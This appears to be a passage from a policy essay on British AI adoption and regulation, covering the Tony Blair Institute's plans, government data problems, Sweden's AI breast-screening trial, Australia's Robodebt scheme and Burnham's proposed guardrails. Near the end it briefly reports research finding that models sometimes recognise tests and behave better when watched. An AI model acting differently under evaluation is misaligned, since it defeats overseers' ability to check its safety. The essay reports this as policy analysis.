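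These results are compatible if customers want someone to check AI and managers dread the paperwork. Assurance would then increase use most where buyers are holding back for fear of a serious mistake, and where a certificate replaces checks they would otherwise have to make, as when a hospital chooses diagnostic software. A certificate won't persuade people to use a chatbot if they ignore it because it doesn't help them do their job.

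Liability also matters to a cautious buyer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published a week before Blair's warning, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital may hesitate to buy software if it will be liable for faults it had no way of finding. A binding rule that put more liability on developers would probably raise prices, but it might also make hospitals more willing to buy.

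### A government rebuilt around AI

In 2024 Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave the clearest description of TBI's "AI-enabled state". Each citizen would have a digital assistant for dealing with public services, and each public employee would have AI support. Ministers would have a "national policy twin", a simulation of the country for testing policies.

All of this depends on shared data. An assistant could tell a new parent which benefits to claim only if it could combine records about income, housing and health, which different bodies hold in different formats. The government's State of Digital Government Review found in January 2025 that 70% of public-sector leaders considered their data poorly coordinated. It also estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems, up from 26% a year earlier, were "legacy" systems, meaning old ones that are expensive or risky to keep running.

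The Tony Blair Institute recognises the problem. *Reimagined State*, a collection of its work on government, warns that without good data AI may expose the state's failings instead of fixing them. The dispute is therefore about whether to fix the data before launching AI tools, and how fast to move. A minister who wants quick results will prefer launching an AI assistant to cleaning up a database that voters won't see.

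TBI's expectations have also been high. In 2024 it estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector working time, or about 90 minutes a day. Its researchers based this figure on GPT-4, an AI model, judging which of nearly 20,000 work tasks AI could help with. Staff in the government's trials of AI office assistants reported saving about 20 to 26 minutes a day. Newer models can do much more, but the gap is large, and the staff's estimates were based on using the tools.

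British governments have most often struggled to move from pilots to wide use. *The Scaling State*, a report by the public services think tank Re:State, observes that governments have published digital strategies "like clockwork" but had trouble turning them into results. It points to how the state funds, buys and takes responsibility for technology. To become a national service, a pilot that succeeded with a small grant and an enthusiastic team needs a permanent budget and someone who will answer for its mistakes.

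In *Why we need a Scaling State*, Hill (2026) compares AI to the electric motor. American factories could buy motors in the 1880s but gained little until the 1920s, when they replaced the motor turning one central shaft with a motor in each machine and rearranged the floor. This comparison supports TBI's case for redesigning government instead of just giving officials chatbots. But the factories took about 40 years, and they could copy rivals that had made the change successfully.

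Some officials already use AI without waiting for a redesign. In a survey of 1,265 civil servants that Hill cites, 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those, or about one in six of everyone surveyed, at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't provided. If a department delays buying an approved tool, its staff may use unapproved ones, which is a good argument for moving faster on simple uses.

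Britain has already tried using the centre to force change. GOV.UK Verify was a single way for people to prove their identity to any department online. Its designers expected 25 million users by 2020, but the National Audit Office found that it had 3.6 million by February 2019. Only about half of the people who tried to sign up succeeded. The tax authority kept its own system. Giving the centre more power to make departments join, as TBI might argue for, would have made even more people use a system that failed about half of those who tried to sign up.

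Devolution also limits the UK government's power. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, schools and planning, which is why the Scottish Parliament could vote on data centres. Scottish patients have a different kind of health-service number from English ones. The UK government could redesign the tax office and most of the benefits system itself, but it would have to negotiate with three other governments to rebuild health services around AI across the UK.

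AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, would need clear limits. An agent that finds a missing document in a benefit claim can do little harm, but one that stops the payment may leave a family without money for food, and the rent may be overdue by the time a person reviews the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for British organisations to automate important decisions, as long as people can challenge them and have a human step in. These safeguards protect claimants who know that software made the decision and have time to challenge it, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't know when AI is affecting their rights.

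### A screening trial and a debt scheme

Sweden's breast-screening programme shows what careful automation can achieve. Normally two radiologists read each scan. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The AI group's radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have caused radiologists to miss more.

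Australia's "Robodebt" scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. From 2015 the welfare agency used software to compare people's benefit claims with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual totals, so the software spread each person's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency then demanded money back and left people to prove that they didn't owe it.

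Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, but the rule it applied was unlawful, so a more accurate program would have failed too. The software didn't need advanced AI, and it would have passed an ordinary software test because its arithmetic was right. The scheme also failed because two agencies shared data that meant different things, which is a risk for any plan to join up government records.

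Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. Independent advice protects people only if someone has to act on it. The main weakness in Britain's testing of frontier models is also that nobody has to act on the results.

The Swedish researchers compared their system with the existing one before anyone proposed using it everywhere, and doctors still made the decisions. Both conditions are compatible with TBI's plans, but this kind of testing is slow. The researchers had to follow women for two years to find out whether more cancers were missed in the AI group.

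### How the British government moved

The government had adopted part of TBI's programme before Blair spoke. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, he scrapped the science and technology department and gave the AI minister a place at cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Narayan now works from the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, much as TBI would want.

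Burnham spoke at the United Nations on 22 September, the day after Blair's warning. That month he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Like Blair, he wanted governments to lead on AI, but mostly by agreeing on how to control it.

Narayan has moved between the two positions. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later he argued that countries must build up their defences and that testing alone is not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). This is a fair criticism of relying on assurance, because testing one company's model does not protect a hospital from an attacker who uses another company's model.

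Narayan sounded most like Blair on 1 October, when he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (Politics Home (2026), *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*). A week later the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By 2 December Narayan was suggesting that he worried about AI causing human extinction (Lynch (2026), *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). That worry is compatible with finding Westminster too gloomy, but it is far from Blair's emphasis.

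Burnham's biggest intervention came on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

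Very little of this conflicts with Blair's advice on adoption. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham predicted huge gains for health research and productivity within a decade. He also announced that he will chair a cabinet committee on AI, which fits TBI's call for a stronger centre. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. None of these measures requires British hospitals or firms to use less AI.

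They also fall short of what the MPs' committee asked for. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, but he only asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help. He didn't announce a law requiring them to accept it.

Burnham's fourth guardrail, that developers keep powerful models away from bad actors, may be harder to reconcile with TBI's proposals, because TBI wants Britain to set up a national open-source AI lab. Open models help countries that don't want to depend on American suppliers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a test before release would be the last chance to stop a dangerous one.

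Burnham also gave a reason to be careful with shared government data. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, had just suffered a cyberattack, and he said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. Joining up records would make a successful attack more valuable. The government's cybersecurity bill will toughen the rules for health, energy and water, but ministers have promised only to review whether it should cover government services.

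### The case for binding rules and a slower pace

TBI's middle way works only if testers can tell whether a model is safe. They often can for today's office software, but Britain's own testers aren't confident that they can for the next generation of frontier models. AISI's directors told Burnham in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof those methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

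If they are right, a model could pass every available test and still be dangerous. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. More testing of the same kind wouldn't solve that. Researchers would need time to invent better methods, which they will have only if developers slow down or the methods improve faster than the models.

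Supporters of binding rules can add that voluntary testing is least reliable when it finds a serious problem. A company has good reason to cooperate while AISI finds bugs that are easy to fix, but much less if AISI finds a problem that would delay a release by six months while a rival catches up. A law would also help a cautious company, since its competitors would face the same delay.

The strongest objection to a pause by Britain alone is that Britain can't make companies in California or Hangzhou slow down. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China.

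Washington and Beijing have no say in how British organisations use AI, so pointing to them is a poor objection to British rules on its use. Parliament could require a public body to test a system on its own cases before automating decisions, tell people when it has used software to judge them, and stop using the system if it fails. Such rules would slow some adoption, but following them would have saved the Australian government a great deal of money.
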